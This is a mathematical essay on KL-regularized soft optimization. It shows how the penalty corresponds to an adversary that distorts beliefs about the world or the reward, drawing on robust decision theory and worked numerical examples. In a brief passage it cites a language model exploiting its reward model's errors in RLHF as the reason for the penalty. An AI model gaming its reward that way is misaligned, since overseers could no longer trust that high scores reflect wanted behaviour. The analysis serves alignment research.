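# Reward ambiguity and world-model ambiguity in robust readings of soft optimization

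## Soft optimization and the two things an agent can be wrong about

Soft optimization means choosing actions by their reward while limiting how far the agent's behavior may move from a reference policy. A policy is a probability distribution over actions. The reference policy, π0, is one that somebody already considers acceptable, such as what a competent person would typically do or what a language model did before reward training. A soft optimizer starts from π0 and shifts probability toward the better-rewarded actions, whereas an ordinary maximizer chooses the single action with the highest reward.

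Soft optimization appeals to people who work on AI safety because they distrust reward functions. Gillen (2023), in *soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, imagines ranking every available policy by its estimated value. The top policy probably ranks first in part because its value was overestimated, so the harder an agent searches for the top policy, the more it selects for overestimates. Randomizing among good policies weakens this selection but also makes the agent less useful. The LessWrong wiki entry *Mild optimization* lists "soft optimization" as one of more than a dozen names for the looser idea that an agent asked to paint one car pink should paint it and stop, not fill the galaxy with pink cars.

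A familiar application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model, a second network fitted to people's judgments of which answers are better. A language model that maximizes the reward model's score alone may exploit its errors, so RLHF typically includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two 2025 projects that trained reasoning models without this penalty. It calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage a bad reward can do without improving the reward.

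### The objective and its solution

The usual objective for a soft optimizer is

maximize E_π[r] − (1/β) KL(π‖π0)

Here π is the policy the agent chooses, E_π[r] is the expected reward under it, and KL(π‖π0) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π0. To compute the divergence, take the logarithm of the ratio π(a)/π0(a) for each action a, then average under π:

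KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π0(a))

Suppose π0 splits 50/50 between two actions and π splits 80/20. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4 = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It isn't symmetric, since swapping π and π0 gives 0.223. If π0 gives an action probability zero while π does not, the divergence is infinite, so a soft optimizer of this kind never takes an action that π0 rules out.

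The policy that maximizes the objective has a simple form, often called a softmax:

π*(a) = π0(a) exp(βr(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(a) exp(βr(a))

Each action's probability is its reference probability times the exponential of its scaled reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With the same 50/50 reference as before, β = 1, and rewards of 1.386 (the logarithm of 4) and 0 for the two actions, the weights are 0.5 × 4 = 2 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which rescale to the 80/20 policy. Its average reward is 1.109 and its penalty is 0.193, for a net of 0.916. Always taking the better action gives a reward of 1.386 and a penalty of 0.693, while staying at 50/50 gives an average reward of 0.693 and no penalty. Both net 0.693, well below the 80/20 policy.

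No other policy does as well, and *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) has a short proof. Solve the softmax formula for the reward, which gives r(a) = (1/β)[log(π*(a)/π0(a)) + log Z], and put this into the objective. The π0 terms cancel and leave

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π‖π*)

Only the divergence still depends on π, and it is zero exactly when π = π*. The maximum is therefore (1/β) log Z, which for the numbers above is log 2.5, or 0.916 as before. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe how this quantity approaches the highest available reward as β grows without limit and the average reward under π0 as β shrinks to zero. A small β means a strong pull toward the reference policy.

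The convention for β varies across the literature. Ortega and Lee divide the penalty by β, as does *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* multiplies the penalty by β, so a larger β there strengthens the penalty.

The softmax rule has interpretations besides the adversarial one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats π0 as a prior and the exponentiated reward as evidence, which makes the softmax policy a posterior. In the information-cost interpretation, which Ortega and Lee summarize, the penalty represents the resources an agent uses to move from a prior plan to a better one when it can't evaluate every alternative. Either interpretation could correctly explain why someone would use the rule without establishing what the rule protects against.

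### Reward and world model

An agent needs a reward and a world model to rank its actions. The reward specifies how good each outcome would be, and the world model gives the probability of each outcome after each action. Ortega and Lee write these as separate terms, with U(x, y) as the utility of taking action x and then observing y, and q(y|x) as the probability of that observation. The value of an action is the sum of U(x, y) over the observations, each weighted by q(y|x).

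An agent can be wrong about the world or about the reward. A coding agent that deletes an old function may wrongly believe that no other program calls it, which is an error about the world. Or it may be right about that but wrong to think its user wanted shorter code, which is an error about the reward. In a one-step problem, the softmax formula doesn't distinguish these errors, because it uses only a single number r(a) for each action, and either a wrong probability or a wrong payoff can make that number wrong.

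A small decision problem makes the difference easier to see. The agent chooses between actions A and B, and the world is in either a good state or a bad one.

| | Good state (probability 1/2) | Bad state (probability 1/2) | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The state probabilities come from the agent's reference model, p0, which is its best single probability model of the world, though the agent suspects it is wrong. The reference policy, π0, is also 50/50, but over the two actions. The example uses the same numbers for convenience, but p0 describes the world and π0 describes behavior, and either can change without the other.

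Now suppose A is really worth only 1.5, the same as B. The good state might have probability 0.375 instead of 0.5, since 0.375 × 4 = 1.5. Or the probability might be right and the good-state payoff might be 3 instead of 4, since 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. These errors have the same effect on A's value, but the two kinds of error can affect B differently. B pays 1.5 in either state, so a mistake about the probabilities can't change its value, whereas a mistake about rewards could make it worth 0.5 or 5. A's mean also stays between 0 and 4 whatever the true probabilities are, while a reward error could move it outside that range unless someone imposes a limit.

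### Ambiguity and the worst case

An agent that knew how likely it was to be wrong could average over the possibilities and still maximize expected reward, but often it doesn't know. Decision theorists call this ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that the agent does not express as one probability distribution. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) traces the term to Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1961 posed decision problems like this one. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. Many people would rather bet on the known urn whichever color wins. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can justify both preferences, because if that probability is p, a bet on red wins with probability p and a bet on black with probability 1 − p, and these can't both be below one half.

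In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, the economists Hansen and Sargent use "ambiguity" more narrowly, to mean not knowing how much weight to give each of several probability models. They use "misspecification" to mean that a model's own probabilities are flawed in some unknown way. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a policy maker with several climate models, who may be unsure which is right and may also fear that none of them is. Both worries concern probabilities, so for a comparison with reward errors they belong together as *model ambiguity*, where an imagined adversary may change the probabilities of events but not the payoff of each outcome. Under *reward ambiguity*, the adversary may change the reward function but not the probabilities.

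A common response to ambiguity is to judge each action by its worst case and pick the action whose worst case is best. This is called minimax choice, or max-min when the quantities are gains rather than losses. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues credit it to Abraham Wald and, in a more general form, to Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. According to *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024), the agent in Gilboa and Schmeidler's version regards a set of distributions as plausible and judges each action by its lowest expected utility within that set.

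The cautious choice depends on the set of possibilities the agent considers. If the agent knows only that the probability of the good state is between 0.3 and 0.7, A's worst case is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and B's is 1.5, so the cautious choice is B. If the range narrows to between 0.45 and 0.55, A's worst case rises to 1.8 and A becomes the cautious choice. If the agent instead trusts its probabilities but suspects that any payoff in the table may be up to 1 too high, A is worth at least 1 and B at least 0.5, so caution again favors A. Here, an agent that takes the safe-looking action B to guard against errors in its rewards is guarding against errors in its probabilities instead.

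One can also leave the adversary's choice unrestricted and penalize it for distance, rather than fix a set. Hansen and Sargent's *multiplier preferences* do this for beliefs, with a penalty of θ per unit of KL divergence from p0, so a small θ means strong distrust of the model. In the two-action example, θ and β both equal 1, but θ scales the penalty for changing the probabilities of the states, while 1/β scales the penalty for changing the probabilities of the actions.

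### From a penalty to an opponent

Hansen and Sargent put an adversary into their criterion on purpose. The soft optimizer's objective has no adversary in it, only a penalty, and it takes a piece of mathematics called the convex conjugate to find one. For a convex function f, the conjugate is

f*(y) = max over x of {xy − f(x)}

Take f(x) = x²/2 and y = 3. The expression 3x − x²/2 is largest at x = 3, where it equals 4.5, so f*(3) = 4.5, and in general f*(y) = y²/2. Brekelmans and colleagues rely on the fact that for well-behaved convex functions a second application of the transform restores the original:

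f(x) = max over y of {xy − f*(y)}

This second formula describes an opponent. Suppose the agent picks x = 3 and faces a penalty of f(3) = 4.5. The penalty can be replaced by an opponent who sees the agent's choice, names a number y, takes 3y from the agent and gives back y²/2. The opponent keeps the most by naming y = 3, which takes 9 and gives back 4.5. The agent therefore loses 4.5, the same amount as under the penalty.

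When x is a policy, the opponent chooses one number for each action, which is naturally read as an amount subtracted from that action's reward. A KL penalty on the policy is then equivalent to an opponent who lowers rewards but is penalized for doing so. This equivalence is a mathematical identity, so it holds whether or not a real opponent exists or a designer had one in mind. The KL penalty also determines how heavily the opponent is penalized for any given set of reductions, so someone who picks KL divergence because it is easy to compute also picks a particular opponent, perhaps without examining it.

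### Robust to what?

Researchers often claim that such penalties make an agent robust, but they don't all mean robust to the same threat. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, study agents that earn a bonus for keeping their actions random, which amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform π0. In one experiment, they trained agents to push an object to a goal and added an obstacle only at test time. The agent trained without the bonus had learned a single route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the agent trained with it had learned many routes and often got past.

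An obstacle is a change in the world, so the experiment appears to show protection against a wrong world model. The accompanying theorem guarantees performance under changed dynamics only if the agent trains on a more pessimistic reward function than the one its designer cares about. The experimental result also doesn't extend to every obstacle. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a large obstacle across a single high-reward path can make agents with randomized actions fail catastrophically.

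Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, distinguish reward uncertainty from transition uncertainty more sharply. They work with Markov decision processes, in which an agent acts over many steps and each action changes the state it faces next. A penalty on the policy, they write, "accounts for reward uncertainty only." To cover uncertain transitions between states, they need an extra term that depends on the value function, the reward the agent can expect from each state onward. This makes sense because the harm from landing in the wrong state depends on how much worse that state is, and a penalty computed from π and π0 alone doesn't contain that information. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) also handles the two separately, with a KL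 penalty for the policy and another mechanism for uncertainty about the transitions.

"Robust" has at least one more meaning in this literature. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) also find that a KL penalty improves robustness, but they mean robustness to tampering with the agent's inputs. Their penalty compares the agent's normal policy with its policy under the worst tampering. That comparison has no fixed π0, and the result doesn't carry over to the objective above.

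One commenter on Gillen's post observed that almost any reasonable regularizer is optimal for some robust problem. If so, it is easy to prove that a penalty makes an agent robust to something, and the useful information is in the feasible set, the changes the adversary may make. In the two-action example, we need to know whether pushing the policy toward 50/50 helps an agent that gives the good state probability 0.5 when the true probability is 0.3, or one that expects a reward of 4 from A when the actual reward is 2.

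## Deriving the adversary that distorts beliefs about the world

Economists have a well-developed theory for an agent whose probabilities may be wrong. Hansen and Sargent set it out in 2001, in *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty*, for a decision maker who has one fully specified model, knows that it is an approximation, and can't spell out the alternatives. Their criterion ranks acts. An act assigns a payoff to each state of the world, so A and B in the two-action example are both acts. The agent picks the act with the highest value of

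V = min over m of { E_m[u] + θ KL(m‖p0) }

Here u is the payoff in each state, m is any probability model of the states, and E_m[u] is the average payoff if m is true. The formula can be read as a game in which the agent commits to an act, then an adversary sees the act and replaces p0 with the model m that makes the total as small as possible. Moving away from p0 lowers the average payoff but raises the penalty, so the adversary stops where further distortion would raise the penalty by more than it lowers the average payoff. The agent can use this formula without believing that the world is hostile. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, describe the adversary as the decision maker's tool for finding out how fragile a decision rule is.

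### The worst-case model

Take A first, and let g be the probability that the adversary gives to the good state. A's average payoff is then 4g, and the adversary minimizes

4g + θ[g log(2g) + (1 − g) log(2(1 − g))]

The 2s appear because p0 gives each state probability 1/2. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so 4 + θ log(g/(1 − g)) = 0, and the odds on the good state are g/(1 − g) = exp(−4/θ). With θ = 1 the odds are about 0.018 to 1, which makes g about 1.8%. A's expected payoff under this model is 0.072, and adding the model's divergence from p0, 0.603, gives 0.675. An agent with this much distrust of its probabilities therefore values A at 0.675, compared with 2 if it trusted them.

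For any number of states, the worst-case model and the value are

m*(s) = p0(s) exp(−u(s)/θ) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(s) exp(−u(s)/θ)

V = −θ log Z = −θ log E_p0[exp(−u/θ)]

Statisticians call the first formula exponential tilting. It multiplies each state's reference probability by a factor that shrinks as the payoff grows, which shifts probability from good states to bad ones. For A, Z is 0.5 × 0.0183 + 0.5 = 0.509, and −log 0.509 is 0.675 again.

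Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, gives a one-line proof, which uses the same algebra as the earlier proof for the softmax policy. For any model m, the criterion equals

−θ log Z + θ KL(m‖m*)

The divergence is zero only at m = m*, so no other model brings the total down as far.

B gives the same reward in both states, so the tilt leaves p0 unchanged and B is worth 1.5 with no penalty. The agent that preferred A by 2 to 1.5 under p0 now prefers B by 1.5 to 0.675.

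The agent uses 1.8% to evaluate A and 50% to evaluate B in the same decision, so 1.8% is not its belief about the good state. Hansen and colleagues give a condition under which a single worst-case model does explain the choice. If it makes no difference whether the agent or the adversary moves first, the robust act is also the ordinary best act under that model. The condition fails here if the agent can only choose A or B. The agent gets 1.5 when it moves first, but 1.532 when the adversary does, because the adversary's best choice is then to set g at 0.375, where A and B both yield 1.5 and the penalty adds 0.032. The two values become equal if the agent may also mix the two actions.

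### From full trust to the worst state

The price θ determines how far the adversary goes. For A, the numbers are these:

| θ | Worst-case probability of the good state | Average payoff under it | Penalty | Value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.0% | 1.960 | 0.020 | 1.980 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 1.605 | 0.196 | 1.801 |
| 3.83 | 26.0% | 1.041 | 0.459 | 1.500 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.072 | 0.603 | 0.675 |
| 0.1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.069 | 0.069 |

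As θ grows without limit, the penalty on distortion keeps the adversary from changing beliefs, and V approaches ordinary expected utility, which is 2 for A. A large but finite θ represents mild distrust of the model, which lowers V below the mean payoff by about the variance divided by 2θ. A has a variance of 4, so the approximation at θ = 10 is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, almost exactly the figure in the table.

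The agent switches from A to B when θ falls below about 3.83. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, finds the same kind of threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. A partly altruistic player who expects cooperation may cooperate, but only if θ, which there measures confidence in that expectation, is high enough. Below the threshold, cooperation can break down even though the expectation was correct.

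As θ falls to zero, V approaches the lowest payoff in any state, as in Wald's minimax rule. Watson and Holmes (2015) object in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* that this rule is extremely pessimistic, because it assumes the worst outcome for each action regardless of the evidence about how likely that outcome is. A positive θ reduces the pessimism, but an unlikely large loss can still dominate V. The adversary's penalty for making a state certain is θ times the logarithm of one over the state's reference probability, which is only 13.8θ for a one-in-a-million state. Suppose an act loses 100 in such a state and has a payoff of zero otherwise. Its expected loss is 0.0001, but at θ = 1 its value is about −86. Whoever sets θ therefore has to compare it with the largest loss the agent might face as well as with typical payoffs.

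The adversary can't give any probability to states that p0 rules out, whatever θ is, just as a soft optimizer can't take an action that π0 rules out. In the continuous-time models of Hansen and colleagues, where a variable drifts and is also moved by random shocks, this means the adversary can change the drift but not the size of the shocks, so an agent that underestimated volatility gets no direct protection against that error.

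### A price or a budget

Instead of a price, one can give the adversary a budget: any model within a divergence of η from p0 is free, and every other model is forbidden. The set of allowed models is a KL ball, and the agent maximizes

K = min over m with KL(m‖p0) ≤ η of E_m[u]

Hansen and Sargent call these *constraint preferences*. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, Strzalecki (2011) writes that they are a special case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's max-min rule, and that applied researchers prefer the version with a penalty because it is easier to solve.

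The worst-case model in the ball is again an exponential tilt of p0, as long as the budget is too small to buy certainty of the worst state. With a budget of 0.603, the adversary's reply to A is the same 1.8% as at θ = 1. The value is different, since K is only the average payoff of 0.072, while V also includes the penalty. Hansen and colleagues show how to convert one into the other, treating θ as the Lagrange multiplier on the budget, meaning the amount by which a little more budget would lower the payoff:

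V(θ) = min over η of { K(η) + θη }

K(η) = max over θ of { V(θ) − θη }

For A at θ = 1, the first line gives 0.072 + 0.603 = 0.675. This is closely related to the convex conjugate, with a dual variable on one side and a quantity on the other.

The two versions can still rank acts differently. A budget of about 0.032 lets the adversary lower the good state's probability to 37.5%, which makes A's worst case 1.5 and leaves the agent indifferent between A and B. A penalty of θ = 7.83 produces the same distortion of A, but an agent with that penalty values A at 1.75 and strictly prefers it to B. Christensen (2019) writes in *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* that the two kinds of preferences are observationally equivalent, yet order plans differently. An economist who sees only the chosen plan can explain it with either version by picking a suitable θ or η for that problem. Hansen and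 colleagues prove that each solution to a budget problem also solves some penalty problem. For the converse, they assume that the order of moves doesn't matter. Neither result provides one θ that matches one η in every decision.

Stakes also affect the two versions differently. Suppose A's payoffs double to 8 and 0. Under a budget, the adversary chooses the same distorted model as before, and A's worst-case payoff doubles. With a fixed penalty of θ = 1 per unit of divergence, the adversary has more to gain from each unit and cuts the probability of the good state from 1.8% to 0.03%. The agent in the penalty version therefore becomes more pessimistic as the stakes rise. This is reasonable if large stakes are a reason to check one's model more carefully, but awkward if only the units of the payoffs have changed. Rescaling θ too fixes the units problem, since Strzalecki shows that multiplying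 every payoff and θ by the same positive number leaves all choices unchanged.

### Why the penalty is KL divergence

KL divergence is convenient, but so are other measures of distance between distributions. Decision theorists have looked for a reason to single it out by working backward from patterns of choice. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterize a broad family, now known as variational preferences, in which the agent maximizes

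min over m of { E_m[u] + c(m) }

The function u represents the agent's attitude to risk, and the cost c represents its attitude to ambiguity. If c is zero inside a set of models and infinite outside it, the agent follows the max-min rule. If c is zero at p0 and infinite elsewhere, the agent maximizes expected utility. Setting c(m) = θ KL(m‖p0) gives multiplier preferences.

The derivation relies mainly on two of the axioms behind this family. Uncertainty aversion requires that an agent indifferent between two acts never consider a mixture of them worse than either. Weak certainty independence applies when two acts are each mixed, in the same proportion, with a payoff that is the same in every state. It requires that replacing this payoff with another constant one not reverse the agent's ranking of the two mixtures. As a result, adding the same amount to an act's payoff in every state raises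 the act's value by that amount.

Strzalecki found that one more axiom narrows the family to multiplier preferences, provided there are at least three separate events that the agent doesn't treat as impossible. The axiom is Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires that the ranking of two acts not depend on their payoffs in states where the two pay the same. Max-min agents can violate it. Suppose there are three states, and an agent knows that the first has probability 1/3 but not how the other 2/3 divides between the second and third. A max-min agent prefers a bet that pays 1 in the first state to a bet that pays 1 in the second, because their worst-case expected payoffs are 1/3 and 0. If both bets also pay 1 in the third state, the first bet's worst case is still 1/3, but the second now pays 1 with a known probability of 2/3. The agent therefore switches to the second bet, even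 though the payoffs changed only in the third state, where the two bets pay the same.

In the proof, the sure-thing principle and the other axioms imply that the agent ranks acts by a sum over states, Σ p0(s) φ(u(s)), for some increasing function φ, so a payoff common to two acts cancels out. The earlier axioms also require that adding a constant k to every payoff leave the ranking unchanged. The only increasing, concave functions that meet both conditions are straight lines, which give expected utility, and the exponential φ(u) = −exp(−u/θ), apart from irrelevant changes of scale. By the formula for V, ranking acts with this exponential is equivalent to ranking them by their value against an adversary penalized for KL divergence. Strzalecki's axioms do not involve entropy, which makes the result more persuasive than an argument that starts from KL divergence.

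Other distances give other adversaries. Hashidate compares KL with a family of related divergences and finds that only KL leads to the exponential formula. With the chi-squared divergence, which averages squared relative changes in probability, V is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 4θ, as long as θ isn't too small. The same θ has different effects under different penalties. At θ = 1, the chi-squared adversary would lower the probability of A's good state to zero and value A at 1, while the KL adversary lowers it only to 1.8% and values A at 0.675.

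How much this supports KL depends on whether the sure-thing principle is a good rule for an agent that doesn't know the probabilities. The max-min agent's reversal above isn't obviously foolish, since each time it picked the bet whose chance of winning it knew. A multiplier agent that distrusts the probabilities of all three states can't choose that way.

### Is this just extra risk aversion?

The formula V = −θ log E_p0[exp(−u/θ)], which contains no adversary or alternative model, also describes an agent that trusts p0 completely but dislikes risk more than u alone implies. Its true utility function is −exp(−u/θ). Control theorists reached the formula through this kind of risk aversion. According to Hansen and colleagues, Jacobson in 1973 and Whittle in 1981 studied "risk-sensitive" control and showed that its solution also solves a robust problem. The skeptic concludes that model doubt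 adds only an interpretation of the formula.

The skeptic is right about bets on a single source of uncertainty. Strzalecki points out that we can't tell the two kinds of agent apart by their choices among such bets. To distinguish them, we need a second source of uncertainty whose probabilities the agent trusts.

Suppose the agent can also bet on a fair coin, and let C pay 4 on heads and 0 on tails. The adversary may distort the probabilities of the good and bad states but not those of the coin, so C has an expected payoff of 2 in either state, and the multiplier agent values it at 2. It ranks C above B and B above A. The risk-averse agent treats A and C as identical gambles, values both at 0.675, and prefers B to either. One choice between A and C is therefore enough to distinguish the two agents. Ellsberg's urns have the same structure, with the known urn in place of the coin, and Strzalecki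 shows that a multiplier agent with any finite θ prefers to bet on the known urn. In another version of the axioms, the probabilities for both sources are subjective, including those for the trusted source, and the agent is more averse to uncertainty from one source than from the other.

The same comparison can measure θ. An experimenter first asks the agent what sure amount it finds as good as the coin bet, which shows how much it dislikes ordinary risk. The experimenter then asks for the sure amount that matches the bet on the uncertain state, and attributes the remaining difference to θ. If payoffs are already in units of utility, an agent that answers 2 and 0.675 has θ = 1, and one that answers 2 and 1.80 has θ = 10.

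This calculation assumes that p0 is 50/50. Christensen shows that in the dynamic models economists fit to data, the reference model and the preference parameters are "jointly underidentified," so an observer can't recover both at once. Likewise, in the example, an agent that values A at 0.675 might have p0 at 50/50 and θ = 1, or might fully trust a model that gives the good state a probability of 17%. Asking the agent to value the opposite bet, which pays 4 in the bad state, would distinguish the two cases, though economists who study a whole economy usually can't run such a test. The agent with θ = 1 values the opposite bet at 0.675 as well, while the agent that fully trusts its model values it at about 3.3.

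The distinction has mattered most in finance, where stocks have earned so much more than safe assets that ordinary risk aversion can't easily explain the gap. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture on this research, recounts that Thomas Tallarini could match the data only with a risk-aversion coefficient, γ, of about 50 or 75, depending on the model of consumption. Robert Lucas replied that nobody finds such numbers in people's insurance deductibles or in the wages of risky jobs. In 2009 Barillas, Hansen and Sargent proposed that much of this apparent risk aversion is really doubt about the model of consumption growth. The two interpretations have the same mathematics, with

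θ = 1 / ((1 − δ)(γ − 1))

where δ is the discount factor, the weight on the next period relative to the present. With γ = 50 and the lecture's δ of 0.995, θ is about 4.1. In the simpler of the two consumption models, a random walk, the corresponding worst case lowers average growth from 0.495% per period to about 0.37%. Fear of slightly slower growth is much easier to credit than a risk aversion of 50. It also changes the policy question, since the high return on stocks may then measure what people would pay to be surer of their model, rather than to live in a steadier economy.

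### Setting θ by what the data could rule out

In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) suggest a test of whether a worst-case model is reasonable, not just easier to credit. The test takes the worst-case model for a candidate θ and considers a statistician who has as much data as the agent, knows that either p0 or the worst-case model produced it, and picks whichever makes the data more likely. If the statistician would be wrong nearly half the time, the two models are practically indistinguishable and the agent has good reason to guard against the worst-case model. If the statistician would almost never be wrong, the agent's own data should already have ruled that model out. Hansen and Sargent recommend the same calculation in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* for keeping the amount of robustness empirically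 plausible.

In the two-action example, suppose the agent has seen the state on a number of independent past occasions. The statistician's average chance of error, over the two models, is as follows:

| θ | Worst-case probability of the good state for A | Error after 10 observations | Error after 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.1% | 37% | 16% |
| 3.83 | 26.0% | 21% | under 1% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.2% | practically 0 |

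An agent with ten observations can hardly justify θ = 1, but it could justify a value near 4, where A and B are about equally good. With a hundred observations, a value near 4 is also hard to justify, and at θ = 10 the agent prefers A. So it makes sense to choose B out of doubt about the probabilities here only when data are scarce, or when the agent suspects that the future will differ from the past, a suspicion that no test on past data can address.

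Anderson and colleagues work in continuous time and derive an upper bound on the error. When the distortion is constant, the bound simplifies to

average error ≤ ½ exp(−N d²/8)

where N is the length of the record and d is the size of the distortion, measured in standard deviations of one period's shock. The distortion enters as a square, so doubling it has the same effect on the bound as collecting four times as much data. For the consumption example d is about 0.245 and the lecture uses 235 periods, which gives a bound of 8.6%. An exact calculation for this simple case gives about 3%. QuantEcon's summary is that modest doubts about the model can stand in for a great deal of risk aversion. That seems fair for part of the effect: a γ of 20 corresponds to an error rate of about 23%. Accounting for the full γ of 50 requires people to fear a growth rate that a statistician with their data would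 tell apart from the reference model 97% of the time.

According to Anderson and colleagues, the agent doesn't just collect more data and correct its model because the relevant alternatives take so long to tell apart that an agent that discounts the future treats its doubt as permanent. This is plausible for an agent that relies on quarterly economic statistics, but less so for one that can run a thousand quick tests before it acts.

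### More than one reference model

So far the agent has had a single p0, but often it has several candidate models and trusts none of them completely. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call the candidates *structured models*, because each has some scientific or practical motivation, and call all other distributions *unstructured*. Their criterion penalizes a distorted model by its distance from the nearest structured one. With KL divergence, this is equivalent to computing the multiplier value of an act under each candidate and taking the lowest. With one candidate, the result is ordinary multiplier preferences. At θ = ∞, the agent isn't worried that all its candidates are wrong, and it follows the max-min rule over them.

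Together, the two worries can reverse a choice that neither reverses alone. Suppose one candidate gives the good state a probability of 50% and another gives it 40%. An agent that trusts the list but is unsure which candidate is right values A at 1.6, the average payoff of A under the second candidate, and prefers A to B. An agent with only the 50% model and θ = 10 values A at 1.80 and also prefers A. With both candidates and θ = 10, A is worth 1.80 under the first candidate and 1.41 under the second, so the agent chooses B. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues build their axioms on cases like this one. If the agent prefers one act under every candidate, the choice is clear. When the ranking depends on the candidate, as it does here, a cautious agent compares the acts by their lowest values across the candidates.

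An agent that considers some candidates more likely than others might prefer to weight them, and many people would average them into one p0 and apply a single θ. Hashidate works out when this shortcut is legitimate. Suppose there is one penalty coefficient for distorting each candidate and another for distorting the weights. If the two coefficients are equal, the agent has exactly multiplier preferences around the average model. For example, suppose the candidates are 40% and 60%, their weights are equal, and both coefficients are 1. A is worth 0.499 under the first candidate and 0.889 under the second, and combining these values with the same exponential formula gives 0.675, the value under the 50/50 average.

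If the penalties differ, the shortcut generally fails. In Hashidate's example, an investor has two forecasts. One gives boom, normal and crash probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the other gives 20%, 30% and 50%. The penalty is 1 for doubting a forecast and 3 for doubting the weights. A claim that pays in the normal state, where the forecasts agree, has the same value as under a single θ of 1. Matching the value of a claim that pays in a boom, where they disagree, requires a θ of about 1.06. The difference is small, but no single θ and p0 reproduce both values. Anyone who averages several models into one p0 therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the agent should doubt the weights exactly as much as it doubts the models.

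## Deriving the adversary that changes the reward

Hansen and Sargent's adversary chooses a probability for each state of the world. The adversary implied by a soft optimizer's penalty instead chooses an amount Δr(a) to subtract from the reward of each action a. A negative Δr(a) raises the reward.

To find this adversary we need the convex conjugate of the penalty (1/β) KL(π‖π0), which is the largest possible gap between a linear term, Σ π(a)Δr(a), and the penalty. Brekelmans and colleagues compute it by letting each π(a) be any nonnegative number, without requiring the numbers to sum to one. For this purpose they write the divergence as

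Σ [π(a) log(π(a)/π0(a)) − π(a) + π0(a)]

The last two terms cancel in the sum when π is a proper policy. At the largest gap the derivative with respect to each π(a) is zero, which gives π(a) = π0(a) exp(βΔr(a)). Putting this back into the gap leaves the conjugate,

(1/β)(E_π0[exp(βΔr)] − 1)

where E_π0 is an average over actions drawn from the reference policy. A second application of the transform recovers the penalty:

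(1/β) KL(π‖π0) = max over Δr of { E_π[Δr] − (1/β)(E_π0[exp(βΔr)] − 1) }

The soft optimizer subtracts this penalty from its expected reward, and the minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum. The agent's problem is therefore

max over π, min over Δr of { E_π[r − Δr] + (1/β)(E_π0[exp(βΔr)] − 1) }

This is a game in which the agent commits to a policy first. The adversary sees the policy, but not which action the agent will draw from it, and then changes the rewards. The last term penalizes the adversary and benefits the agent by the same amount, which grows exponentially with the size of the reward cuts.

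For a fixed π, the adversary's best reply again comes from setting a derivative to zero:

Δr(a) = (1/β) log(π(a)/π0(a))

The adversary cuts the reward of every action that the agent takes more often than π0 does, and raises the reward of every action that the agent takes less often. Raising a reward reduces the adversary's penalty, and it gives the agent little when the agent rarely takes that action. Under the adversary's best reply, E_π0[exp(βΔr)] is the sum of the agent's action probabilities, which is 1, so the penalty is zero. At β = 1, cutting the reward of every action by another 0.1 would gain the adversary 0.1 but increase its penalty by exp(0.1) − 1, or about 0.105.

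### The feasible set and the guarantee

Because the payment is zero at the best reply, we can drop it and put a limit on the adversary instead. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that the adversary does the same damage if it pays nothing but may choose only perturbations with

E_π0[exp(βΔr)] ≤ 1

These perturbations make up the feasible set. A short argument shows why the limit works. For any feasible Δr, define q(a) = π0(a) exp(βΔr(a)). The numbers q(a) sum to at most one, and the average amount that the adversary takes from the agent is

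E_π[Δr] = (1/β)[KL(π‖π0) − E_π[log(π/q)]]

The last average is never negative when q sums to one or less, and it is zero only when q equals π. The adversary can therefore lower the agent's expected reward by at most (1/β) KL(π‖π0), and it reaches that maximum only with the best reply above. When the limit holds with equality, q is a probability distribution over actions, so choosing a perturbation is equivalent to choosing a policy, and the most damaging choice is the agent's own policy.

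Rearranged, the same line gives the guarantee. For every feasible Δr,

E_π[r − Δr] ≥ E_π[r] − (1/β) KL(π‖π0)

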